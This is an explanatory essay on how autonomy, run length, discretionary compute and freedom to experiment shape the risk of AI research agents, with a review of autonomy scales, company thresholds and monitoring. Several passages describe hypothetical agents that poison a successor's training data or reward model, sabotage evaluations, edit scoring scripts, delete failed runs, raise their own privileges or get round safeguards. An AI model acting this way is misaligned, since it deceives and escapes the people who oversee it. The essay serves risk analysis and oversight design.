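# How autonomy, run length, compute and freedom to experiment change the risk of AI research agents

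## What an AI research agent is given, and how it could do harm

An AI research agent is an AI system that does research by using tools. It writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and chooses the next step. The companies that build the most advanced AI models now use such agents in their own work, including making better models. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The companies' use of these agents is a form of internal deployment, which means using an AI system inside the company that built it, often before public release.

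AI research agents pose an unusual risk because an agent that does the research badly, or with aims its operator never intended, can affect the next model, the tests that model must pass, or the company's understanding of how safe it is. The level of risk depends partly on the agent's underlying model and partly on four grants from the operator: autonomy, run length, compute, and freedom to launch experiments without human approval.

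### From question to next experiment

The language model in an agent only produces text. A program called the scaffold finds the commands in that text, runs them on a computer and returns the output to the model. The agent does research by repeating this loop many times.

Suppose an agent is asked why a piece of software runs slowly, and is given instructions and access to the code. It plans by listing possible causes and picking one to test. It writes the code for the test and launches a run, which may occupy a chip for seconds or a whole cluster for days. It then reads the results, which might be timings, error messages or the score of a newly trained model, and decides whether to run another test, make a new plan or write an answer.

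A person can check the agent's work at any stage of the research cycle. Someone who reads the plan can catch a bad idea early, and someone who approves each experiment before it runs can control how much compute the agent uses. Neither check covers whether the agent interpreted its results correctly.

Suppose a company uses the same model for two jobs. In the kernel task, an engineer asks it to speed up a kernel, a small piece of code that performs one operation on an AI chip. The engineer approves every run, each run takes minutes on a single chip, and the job ends the same afternoon. In the training week, the company asks the model a broad question: which mixture of training data makes a small model better at following instructions? The company gives it seven days, a budget of chip time and a login to the training cluster. The model designs its own experiments, trains small models, scores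 them and starts the next round without asking anyone. At the end it recommends a mixture, and a team uses that recommendation to choose the data for a much larger model.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between an agent that tunes kernels and the "automated AI researcher" that companies hope to build. The tuner makes operational decisions about how efficiently models run, while the researcher could shape the training and evaluation of a successor model. These two agents may well differ in ability, though, whereas keeping the model fixed isolates the effect of what an agent is given.

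The training week is also not an example of the automated researcher, because a person still chose the question. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. The training week is still plausible, since Pistillo and colleagues point to a project at the AI company Anthropic in which agents designed every experiment and people did little beyond setting the direction.

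### The four grants

Autonomy is the share of the work and decisions left to the AI, and researchers rank it on scales of levels. In the kernel task, the engineer picks the function and the agent works out how to speed it up. In the training week, the agent also decides which mixtures to compare, how many models to train, and when a result is solid enough to build on.

Run length is how long an agent works before it stops or someone checks on it. If the agent filters its data wrongly on the first morning of the training week, it will train every later model on bad data, and nobody will read the logs until the week is over. The same mistake in the kernel task would last only until the next approval.

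Discretionary compute, the processing power an agent may spend on experiments of its own choosing without asking permission, is the compute quantity to watch. The agent in the training week could use its budget to train many small models or one larger one. It might also start other agents to help. Pistillo and colleagues think discretionary compute is especially important to measure because compute limits how fast AI research can go.

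An agent is free to launch experiments if it can start them without sign-off, meaning human approval that is required before an action can go ahead. For example, the agent can submit a training run to the cluster's queue, and the run starts without anyone approving it.

These grants can be made separately, although companies tend to have reasons to extend all of them at once. An agent may have a large compute budget and still need approval for every job, or it may be free to launch whatever it likes on a single old chip. Pistillo and colleagues draw a related distinction between direction-setting, which is deciding what to investigate and which experiments to run, and authorization, which is approving decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. The agent in the training week sets direction within its question and starts its own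 small runs. It doesn't approve decisions on that scale, but its recommendation will go to the people who do.

### Capability, propensity, affordance, permission

The effects of granting an AI research agent autonomy, longer runs, compute or freedom to experiment depend on the model, and discussions of them quickly go wrong without precise terms. Many of the terms come from Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work.

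**Capability** is what a model can do when it tries and has the tools the task needs. The condition about trying follows a philosophical account adopted in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). On that account, a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add that the conditions must be ideal and the resources sufficient, so capability may be well above everyday performance. By this definition, the model in the kernel task is already as capable of designing training experiments as it will be in the training week, although nobody has asked it to design any.

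**Propensity**, for a research agent, is how likely the model is to attempt an action its operator did not authorise. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, uses the word more broadly for any tendency to show one behaviour over another, as when a chatbot can produce offensive text but usually declines. If a research agent's preferred data mixture scores badly and the scoring script is in a folder it can edit, its capability determines whether it could doctor the script without leaving a trace, while its propensity determines how often it would try.

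An **affordance** is a resource or channel through which an agent can affect the world, such as compute, internet access or a training cluster. A **permission** is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. Stix and colleagues show how a system can have one without the other. It may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. A research agent might likewise have a login to the cluster but be told to submit only short jobs.

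That case shows that a permission may or may not be technically enforced. The cluster's software may reject long jobs, so the agent would have to bypass that control to exceed its limit. Or the limit may be only a line in the agent's instructions, in which case it holds only as reliably as the model follows instructions. Two agents with identical permissions on paper can therefore differ greatly in how easily they could exceed them.

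Usage also varies between authors. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agentic systems, capabilities are the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. A company that cuts the internet connection then removes a capability. In Apollo's vocabulary it removes an affordance and the model stays as able as before. Sharkey and colleagues make room for both ideas by splitting the term:

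- *Absolute capabilities* cover everything a system could do given any affordances whatever.
- *Contextual capabilities* cover what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A trained model in cold storage is absolutely capable of holding a conversation, but contextually it cannot.
- *Reachable capabilities* add what it could do with affordances it might obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add six-digit numbers, but can browse the web, reaches addition through an online calculator.

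Reachable capability is a particular problem for research agents, because they can make new tools by running code and training models. In the training week, an agent that lacks some skill might train a small model that has it. Stix and colleagues note that control over cloud accounts and credentials would let a system assign itself resources or raise its own privileges. The kernel task gives an agent far fewer ways to gain capabilities.

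In these terms, compute is an affordance and freedom to launch experiments is a permission. Autonomy and run length determine how much of the research cycle the agent completes, and how many times, before a person sees the work. None of the four changes the model's absolute capabilities.

### Harm by action and harm by belief

An agent can do harm by misusing compute, altering a training run, or reaching systems outside its task. Pistillo and colleagues describe an agent that uses compute to improve its own skill at cyberattack so that it can get round the company's safeguards. They also describe one that poisons a successor's training data or its reward model, a second model whose scores steer the training. The successor might then share the agent's unwanted aims or have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

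If that successor goes on to do research itself, the fault can pass to later generations, each more capable than the last. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", where misalignment means pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The cycle could end in loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. This scenario is hypothetical, and it requires that the agent is already misaligned, that it has access to the training material, and that the company's checks miss the change.

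The agent has little opportunity to do any of this in the kernel task, because it works on one piece of code and one chip, and the engineer sees each run before it starts. Still, a busy engineer may approve a few odd lines of code. The agent does have the opportunity in the training week. It prepares training data and starts training runs as part of the job, so a poisoned data set would look much like ordinary work from outside. According to Sarma and colleagues, such agents have access comparable to an insider's, covering a company's most sensitive code, data and models.

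An agent can also cause harm by producing a wrong or slanted result that somebody believes. This takes almost no access. An agent with no cluster or internet connection, whose only job is to summarise other people's test logs, could report that a safety test went well when it went badly. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a company could deploy a misaligned successor with too few safeguards because an agent sabotaged the evaluation. They also raise slower harms, such as research that drifts towards model designs people will find hard to monitor, or safety experiments that use up resources and so delay alignment work.

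An agent can do harm without bad aims. Stix and colleagues treat misalignment and malfunction as separate triggers for loss of control, and an accidental statistical error can mislead a company as badly as a deliberate one. Deliberate errors are probably harder to find, because a capable agent could choose the ones reviewers are most likely to miss.

How much damage a false result does depends on how hard it is to check and on what people build on it. Anybody can time a kernel and compare its output with the old one's. Still, the kernel task is not quite as harmless as Pistillo and colleagues' contrast suggests, because a kernel that gains speed through careless rounding might pass a short comparison and then slightly degrade every model trained with it. The recommendation from the training week is much harder to check, because a team would have to repeat a good part of the experiments, and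 it handed over the week to avoid doing them. Pistillo and colleagues also expect reviewers to find misalignment harder to spot in high-level decisions than in narrow operational tasks.

An agent can combine the two kinds of harm, for example by deleting its failed runs before it writes the summary. They still need different defences, because restricting access to the training cluster prevents an agent from altering a run but not from writing a false sentence in a report.

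### Judging the model and judging the system

A model-level assessment uses test tasks to measure the trained model's capability and propensity. It gives the same verdict on whether the AI is dangerous in the kernel task and the training week, because both use the same model. A system-level assessment also covers the model's tools, permissions and supervision, so the kernel task could reasonably pass and the training week fail.

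A model's test scores can overstate or understate the danger it poses in use. A model that scores high on sabotage tests may have little chance to use that skill if it runs on one chip while an engineer watches. A model with unremarkable scores may become dangerous because of what engineers add to it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that has no offensive cyber ability on its own but may gain it when its prompt includes documentation for attack software. They therefore count prompts, scaffolding and attached databases as parts of the system to be evaluated. A model can also do harm without any dangerous skill if a team believes its errors.

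What an agent is used for matters as well as its equipment. Stix and colleagues compare two military systems, one that transcribes archive documents and one that takes part in targeting, and count only the second as a high-stakes deployment. They include AI research and development among the high-stakes environments. Both halves of the example are in that environment, but their uses differ.

Assessing models is still useful in practice, because one model serves many uses and a thorough test of it can inform all of them. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. An enforced limit on access does some good even when a test is wrong, because it restricts what the agent can do whatever its aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025),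 an American think tank, argues that a single model is a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. It does not see rules about uses as an easy replacement, since they can be just as onerous.

A system-level verdict goes out of date when somebody lengthens the run or drops an approval step. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of any proposal to widen a system's affordances. They also argue that scrutiny should rise with absolute capability and with affordances, which they treat as independent of each other. That independence does not establish that the two multiply each other's effect on risk. A company that ran safety tests only on new models would not run one when it moved its existing model from the kernel task to the training week.

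## Scales that rank agents by autonomy

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels of automation. At the bottom, the human operator does everything. Halfway up, the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At the top, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the operator about it. The best-known descendant is the driving scale from SAE International, an engineering society, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, and at level 3 the driver must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody has to be ready, as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. Level 5 removes those conditions.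 Both scales rank ways of dividing a job between a person and a machine, as do the newer scales for AI agents.

### What is left for the user to do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To show that changing the user's role alone can change the level, they imagine an agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer and always gets the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

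- **L1, operator.** The user plans and does the work, and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest search terms or summarise a report, but it does nothing until the user asks or approves.
- **L2, collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take back the agent's part at any moment.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
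- **L4, approver.** The agent works alone until something blocks it, such as a missing password, a failure it cannot get past, or an action that needs the user's approval. The user can list such actions in advance.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The kernel task belongs at L4 because the engineer's only remaining role is to approve. It is an unusual L4 case, though, because the engineer approves every run, while Feng and colleagues intend approval only for consequential actions. The training week belongs at L5, or at L4 with an empty approval list if the agent would still stop to ask for a missing password. The two setups are at most one level apart, and a single software setting can account for the difference.

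Such a small step in autonomy may make little difference to danger. Feng and colleagues make this point about AI companies' own safety frameworks, some of which treat the ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. Under those frameworks, an L5 agent that earns money alone would count as more dangerous than an L4 agent that fails to. But the risks are about the same if the L4 agent needs only a quick approval from its user to succeed.

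Feng and colleagues also deliberately leave what an agent can reach out of the ladder. They treat that as a matter of agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which a small set of tools restricts. Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. An agent's place on the ladder therefore gives no information about its tools, which are affordances in the previous section's terms.

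Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI. If the company running the training week adds a second agent that approves each experiment, the setup therefore drops from L5 to L4, even though no person has looked at anything.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and can choose it separately from capability. A model that scores well on every benchmark has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, while a weak model can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

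This seems right as a claim about what developers can do, and it is why one model could do both the kernel task and the training week. It is less clear how free the choice is in practice. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and approval takes time. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. As the model improves, waiting for approval is likely to catch fewer mistakes, and skipping it becomes more tempting. Autonomy would then tend to rise with capability even though nothing forces it to, which would make the effects of the two hard to separate by observing what companies do.

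If autonomy is a choice, an outside body can check it and set a limit. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuing body would run private tests, then grant the certificate or send the case back.

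A certificate covers one set of technical specifications and one environment, so a new tool or a new setting can invalidate it. A company that moved the kernel agent onto the training cluster would have to apply again. Engineers who build research agents often change the scaffold, and each change could require a renewal. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but someone would still have to decide which updates are minor.

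The proposed test for assigning a level is less convincing. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. Otherwise, a standby user starts giving approvals and rejections, as at L4, then adds advice, and so on down the levels until the agent succeeds. The agent's level is set by the least user involvement it needs to pass.

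But this procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on capability. An incompetent agent that was designed to run alone and never asks for help would fail the first round and get a low level. Feng and colleagues set out to separate autonomy from capability, but this procedure partly mixes the two. For a research agent, a safer test would also record what the agent does when it could ask for help but doesn't.

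Feng and colleagues expect the risks of L5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think L5 might be justified where the agent works in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. AI companies could plausibly claim that the second condition applies to their own research. Some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents at all.

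### A scale for AI research tasks

The ladder of user roles applies to any agent, from a shopping assistant to a coding tool. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a scale specific to AI research. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote it because they wanted a direct way to track how much of AI research is automated. Forecasters had mostly relied on proxies such as the growth of compute or scores on coding tests, which can rise while large parts of the job are still not automated, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear test of success.

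Denain, Kwon and Ho modelled their list of tasks on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. O\*NET's own entries are far too broad for this purpose. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. The new list has more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for instance, includes watching training runs and keeping large clusters healthy and public services stable. The researchers split a task in two whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

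They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. Later users of the scale write these ratings as AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. The right-hand column below applies each level to the question from the training week.

| Level | What the AI and the person do | Choosing a mixture of training data |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | The AI adds nothing. | Researchers do all the work. |
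| AL1, marginal | The AI is sometimes handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text. The work itself doesn't change. | A researcher asks for a list of public data sets. |
| AL2, assists | The AI speeds up parts of the task. A person mostly drives and reviews everything. | The AI writes a filtering script and a researcher checks it. |
| AL3, collaborates | The AI does large chunks under close direction. A person makes the calls and joins the pieces. | A researcher names the mixtures to compare, and the AI trains and scores the models. |
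| AL4, leads | The AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. | The AI picks the mixtures, compares them and recommends one. A researcher reviews the recommendation. |
| AL5, autonomous | The AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. | The AI compares mixtures and puts the winner into the next training run. |

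Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and asks for better methods. Another problem is that the lower levels mainly describe how useful the AI is, while the upper ones mainly describe how closely a person supervises it. A task may be rated AL2 because no model can do more of it, or because the company won't let a model do more. The risks differ, because in the second case the company could move to AL4 overnight by changing a policy. A rating on Epoch AI's scale therefore reflects both the model's capability and a design choice, whereas Feng and colleagues rank only the design choice.

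The kernel task is AL4 because the agent works from a high-level request and the engineer approves what it does. If the engineer also chose each test, it would be AL3. The training week's rating depends on how finely the work is divided. It is also AL4 if treated as one large task, since a person asked the question and a team decides what to do with the answer. But if it is split into smaller tasks, such as choosing the next experiment or watching a run, much of it is AL5 because nobody is involved in those steps.

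The two scales give different results when comparing the training week with the kernel task. The training week is probably one level higher by user role, but the two may be at the same level by automation of the whole task. The scales differ more sharply on the version of the training week in which a second AI approves each experiment. Feng and colleagues allow an AI to be the user, so the second AI's approval lowers the setup to L4 on their scale. It doesn't change the level on Epoch AI's scale, which is based on human involvement. Epoch AI's rating is better here for anyone worried about losing human control. People at AI companies already review only a tiny share of what their agents do, so recording that an experiment was "approved" is almost meaningless without recording who approved it.

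### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic was the first company to publish its own levels. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale.

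Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, which corresponds to AL4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none of it at AL5. So roughly two thirds was at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions.

That is a very large change in six months, but a smaller one than a twenty-six-fold rise in autonomy would be. The share counts all work that has reached a level, however narrowly. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a quarter of the work could have moved past the threshold because the model improved modestly or because people directed it a little less closely. The figure doesn't show which of these happened.

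The ratings should be read with some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. A model could misread a chat log in which a researcher quietly fixed the AI's mistakes, or overrate work that resembles its own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic also has reasons to want the number higher, to show that its product is good, and lower, to look careful, so it is hard to guess the direction of any bias.

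The finding that nothing reached AL5 also depends on the definition. By Mint's account, Anthropic defines AL5 as an AI being able to identify a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. Epoch AI requires only that a task be done from end to end with little or no human involvement. The training week would not meet Anthropic's definition, because a person supplied the problem and a team acts on the result, but many of its steps would meet Epoch AI's. Readers told that no AI research is "fully autonomous" could easily miss that an AI may still run experiments unsupervised for a week.

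The 26% doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment, although Pistillo and colleagues read it that way. By definition, a person approves the output of any AL4 task, and Pistillo and colleagues note that people at these companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They also point out that Epoch AI's task list includes research decisions, such as whether to commit a large amount of compute to a project, but leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. The ratings therefore wouldn't show who controls the monitors even if a company automated every task on the list.

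There is nothing to compare Anthropic's figures with. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed in each category of Epoch AI's task list, but not automation levels. A success rate is closer to a measure of capability, and it could be high even at a company that supervises every step.

Epoch AI raises the more distant problem that the list describes how people do research now. AI agents may not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share information another way. They might even make progress in a way that looks nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would not cover at all.

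### A second axis

An average can hide whether AI leads entire lines of research, which matters most. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks of equal size, and reports that AI leads 26% of the tasks. That figure could mean that AI leads two or three tasks in every line, while people do or direct most of the work in each. It could also mean that AI leads all ten tasks in each of two lines and six tasks elsewhere.

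Pistillo and colleagues warn about the second pattern, in which people might be involved in most of a company's work on average while AI leads every task in one line of research, from the first idea to the final analysis. They call this a closed loop and want companies to report the level for each category of task and flag any line of research where every task is at AL4 or above. The flag would be easy to produce and much more informative than a company-wide share. "Closed" is a strong word, though, because somebody is still supposed to supervise and approve each AL4 task, and whether the loop is closed depends on how carefully they do so.

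Pistillo and colleagues add a second measurement because even a complete set of levels would not distinguish the kernel task from the training week. Their chart shows the automation level on the horizontal axis and the agent's affordances and permissions on the vertical axis. The vertical axis covers what a single agent, or a group that can coordinate, can use without human approval: compute for experiments of their own choosing, training runs, and the evaluation suites that test new models. They reason that an agent with more of these things can run more and larger experiments, and start more helpers, before any person has to agree.

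This chart does separate the two setups, almost entirely on the vertical axis. The kernel agent sits near the bottom because it can't start a run on its own. The agent in the training week sits far higher, at the same automation level or slightly to the right.

Sarma and colleagues, at the American research institute RAND, also treat an agent's "autonomy level" as only one of the factors that determine how much oversight it needs. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same RAND work for the resources on their vertical axis. An agent that leads every task on a single chip might need little more than a check of its results, while an equally autonomous agent with access to a successor's training run would need someone to watch the run itself. Little information is available about the second kind of agent. According to Sarma and colleagues, no leading AI company systematically reports how much compute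 it uses for experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in its models comes from AI's ideas.

Pistillo and colleagues place the most severe risk of losing control in the top right of the chart, where autonomy and access are both high, and they say that companies are moving rapidly towards it. The chart is an illustration with no measured positions, and the claim about that corner rests on an argument about what an agent there could do. The chart also doesn't show how autonomy and access combine. The top right would be the worst corner whether each added its own amount of risk or multiplied the effect of the other. To tell which is true, somebody would have to measure whether a given increase in access does more harm at high autonomy than at low.

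The vertical axis also combines things that are hard to compare. One agent might have a huge compute budget but no access to the evaluation suites, while another has almost no compute but can edit those suites. It isn't obvious which should rank higher, because the first could do more damage by training a model and the second by making a dangerous model look safe. Pistillo and colleagues suggest starting with discretionary compute, which at least has a unit of measurement, but an agent that only summarises test logs would then score close to zero despite the harm it could do.

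Run length appears on neither axis. An agent that works for an afternoon and one that works for a week would be at the same point on the chart if they had the same automation level and permissions. Feng and colleagues mention that agents at the higher levels work over longer periods, but they don't measure the period or use it to set the level. Anyone describing all four grants would need to report at least the time between human checks alongside the chart.

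### Making companies report their levels

In November 2026 California considered requiring this kind of measurement by law. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared recommendations for the governor, Gavin Newsom. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it proposed requiring companies to report automation levels much as Anthropic had done voluntarily. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The proposals were not law, and legislators could propose bills from 7 December, when they were due to return to Sacramento.

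Together, the two disclosures would cover something on each axis of the chart, which is more than any company had offered. But both could miss what distinguishes the training week. If companies reported levels only as shares of all their work, as Anthropic did, the figures could hide a line of research led entirely by AI. A total for compute doesn't show how much of it the agents may use without asking, so a company that approves every job could report the same total as one that approves none.

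The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes as an AI model being able to design its own successor without human input. Such a cap needs a test for when human input has stopped, and the scales differ on when that happens. Under the strict reading of AL5, a company could let agents do all the research on a successor and stay below that level by having one person approve the result. As in Feng and colleagues' example of the L4 agent that needs a single click, the approval would change the agent's level but might change the risk very little.

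## The view that model capability sets the risk

Some researchers and companies think the risk comes mainly from the model itself. On this view, the company in the running example took on most of its risk when it finished training its model. The choice between the kernel task and the training week matters much less, because chip time, logins and approval rules are settings outside the model that people often change.

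### Why look at the model first

A model's capability can outlast the limits on its access. An engineer can give the kernel agent a login to the training cluster in a minute, perhaps to help a colleague meet a deadline, but nobody can remove its skill at designing experiments that quickly. A careful company could repeat its safety assessment each time access changes, but people who focus on capability doubt that companies will do so reliably. They prefer to assume that the model will one day have every kind of access, and ask whether it would be safe then.

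A company also can't test a model for uses it hasn't thought of. One team might check that a model writes sound code, and a year later another team might ask it to choose the training data for its successor. An estimate of the model's maximum capability covers both jobs, as long as the estimate is right and better scaffolding doesn't later raise that maximum.

The most troubling argument is that a capable enough model may obtain access that nobody gave it. A model that is good at finding flaws in software may find one in the software that confines it, and a persuasive model might talk an employee into approving a request. The model's skill then determines what the agent can reach, whatever permissions the company meant it to have. If this is right, access is no longer a separate factor in the risk, because it partly depends on capability. Some researchers express this dependence as a formula.

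Better procedures could address the concerns about later access and untested uses. They would help less with access that an agent acquires for itself, because no one at the company decides to grant it.

### A halt or a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that no limits would contain a superhuman system. Developers cannot choose the goals that models acquire in training, they argue, so a very capable system would probably have goals of its own and a reason to avoid being stopped. If it were also better than people at planning, science and persuasion, it would find ways round its barriers that the designers had missed. Similarly, a beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares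 therefore want an international halt to the development of such systems.

People who make this argument treat capability as decisive because they assume the other factors are already fixed. They expect a system to have bad propensities by default and to get whatever access it needs. Critics can dispute both assumptions. The argument also concerns a system that outclasses people at everything relevant, and it doesn't establish how capable a system must be before limits stop working. It is therefore little help in assessing a 2026 agent that may be better than most engineers at finding software flaws but worse at other things.

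The large developers also start from capability, but they use it to decide how much protection a model needs, and the remaining risk depends on that protection too. A developer names an ability that would make severe harm possible, tests its models for it, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. Many of those safeguards limit access, so a developer who relies on them must believe that such limits can work.

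### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability under its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

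A model reaches the High level in self-improvement when it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in self-improvement triggers only security controls, while High capability in cybersecurity probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A research agent that crossed only the self-improvement threshold could therefore get better protection against theft without any new restriction on what it may do. OpenAI had also not yet specified its response to Critical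 capabilities.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the rating to mean that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra would therefore keep its Critical rating on a machine with no tools, even though it could do far less damage there.

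OpenAI's response to the rating depends on whether the model has access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new monitoring rules for tests and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI must monitor work that involves tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It must monitor every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI thus chooses which models to monitor by their capability and which of their jobs to monitor by access to tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a practical reason not to apply it everywhere.

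OpenAI also plans to broaden the framework to account for the environments its models operate in. Most of the document dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of alignment, monitoring, blocking safeguards and sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers. The company still uses capability thresholds, but it increasingly judges a model together with its environment.

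### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is built around a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In these reports, the company states how dangerous it thinks its models are and argues for that assessment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that these documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

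*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, describes two ways Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect its models' rate of improvement to double, so that they progress as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, caused a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

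Anthropic distinguishes this doubling from a doubling of researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips, so overall progress can speed up by much less than any one person's work.

The pace of progress depends partly on how a company uses its models, so a threshold based on it measures the grants as well as capability. If the company in the running example kept the same model but replaced most of its kernel-style jobs with training weeks, research might speed up enough to cross the threshold. The same is true of OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, because a model's impact on researchers depends on how much they let it do.

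### Judging a model after the tests saturate

To apply a threshold, a company has to find out which side of it a model is on. This has become difficult for AI research because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests. Such saturated tests can't measure how far a model's ability extends beyond them. The forum post *wunan's Shortform* describes an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, in which all the tests of AI research were close to saturation. Heavy users of the model gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in their own work, though wunan thought these estimates were inflated.

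In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its evidence again included staff opinion, from a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

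METR objected to the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of Anthropic's survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the misjudgment may well persist with better ones.

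METR also found that Anthropic, in its argument, had considered whether a model could fully automate research but had missed the possibility that AI might speed research up a great deal before then. That matters for the training week, where the agent is nowhere near replacing the whole research staff but could still change how fast the company's research goes.

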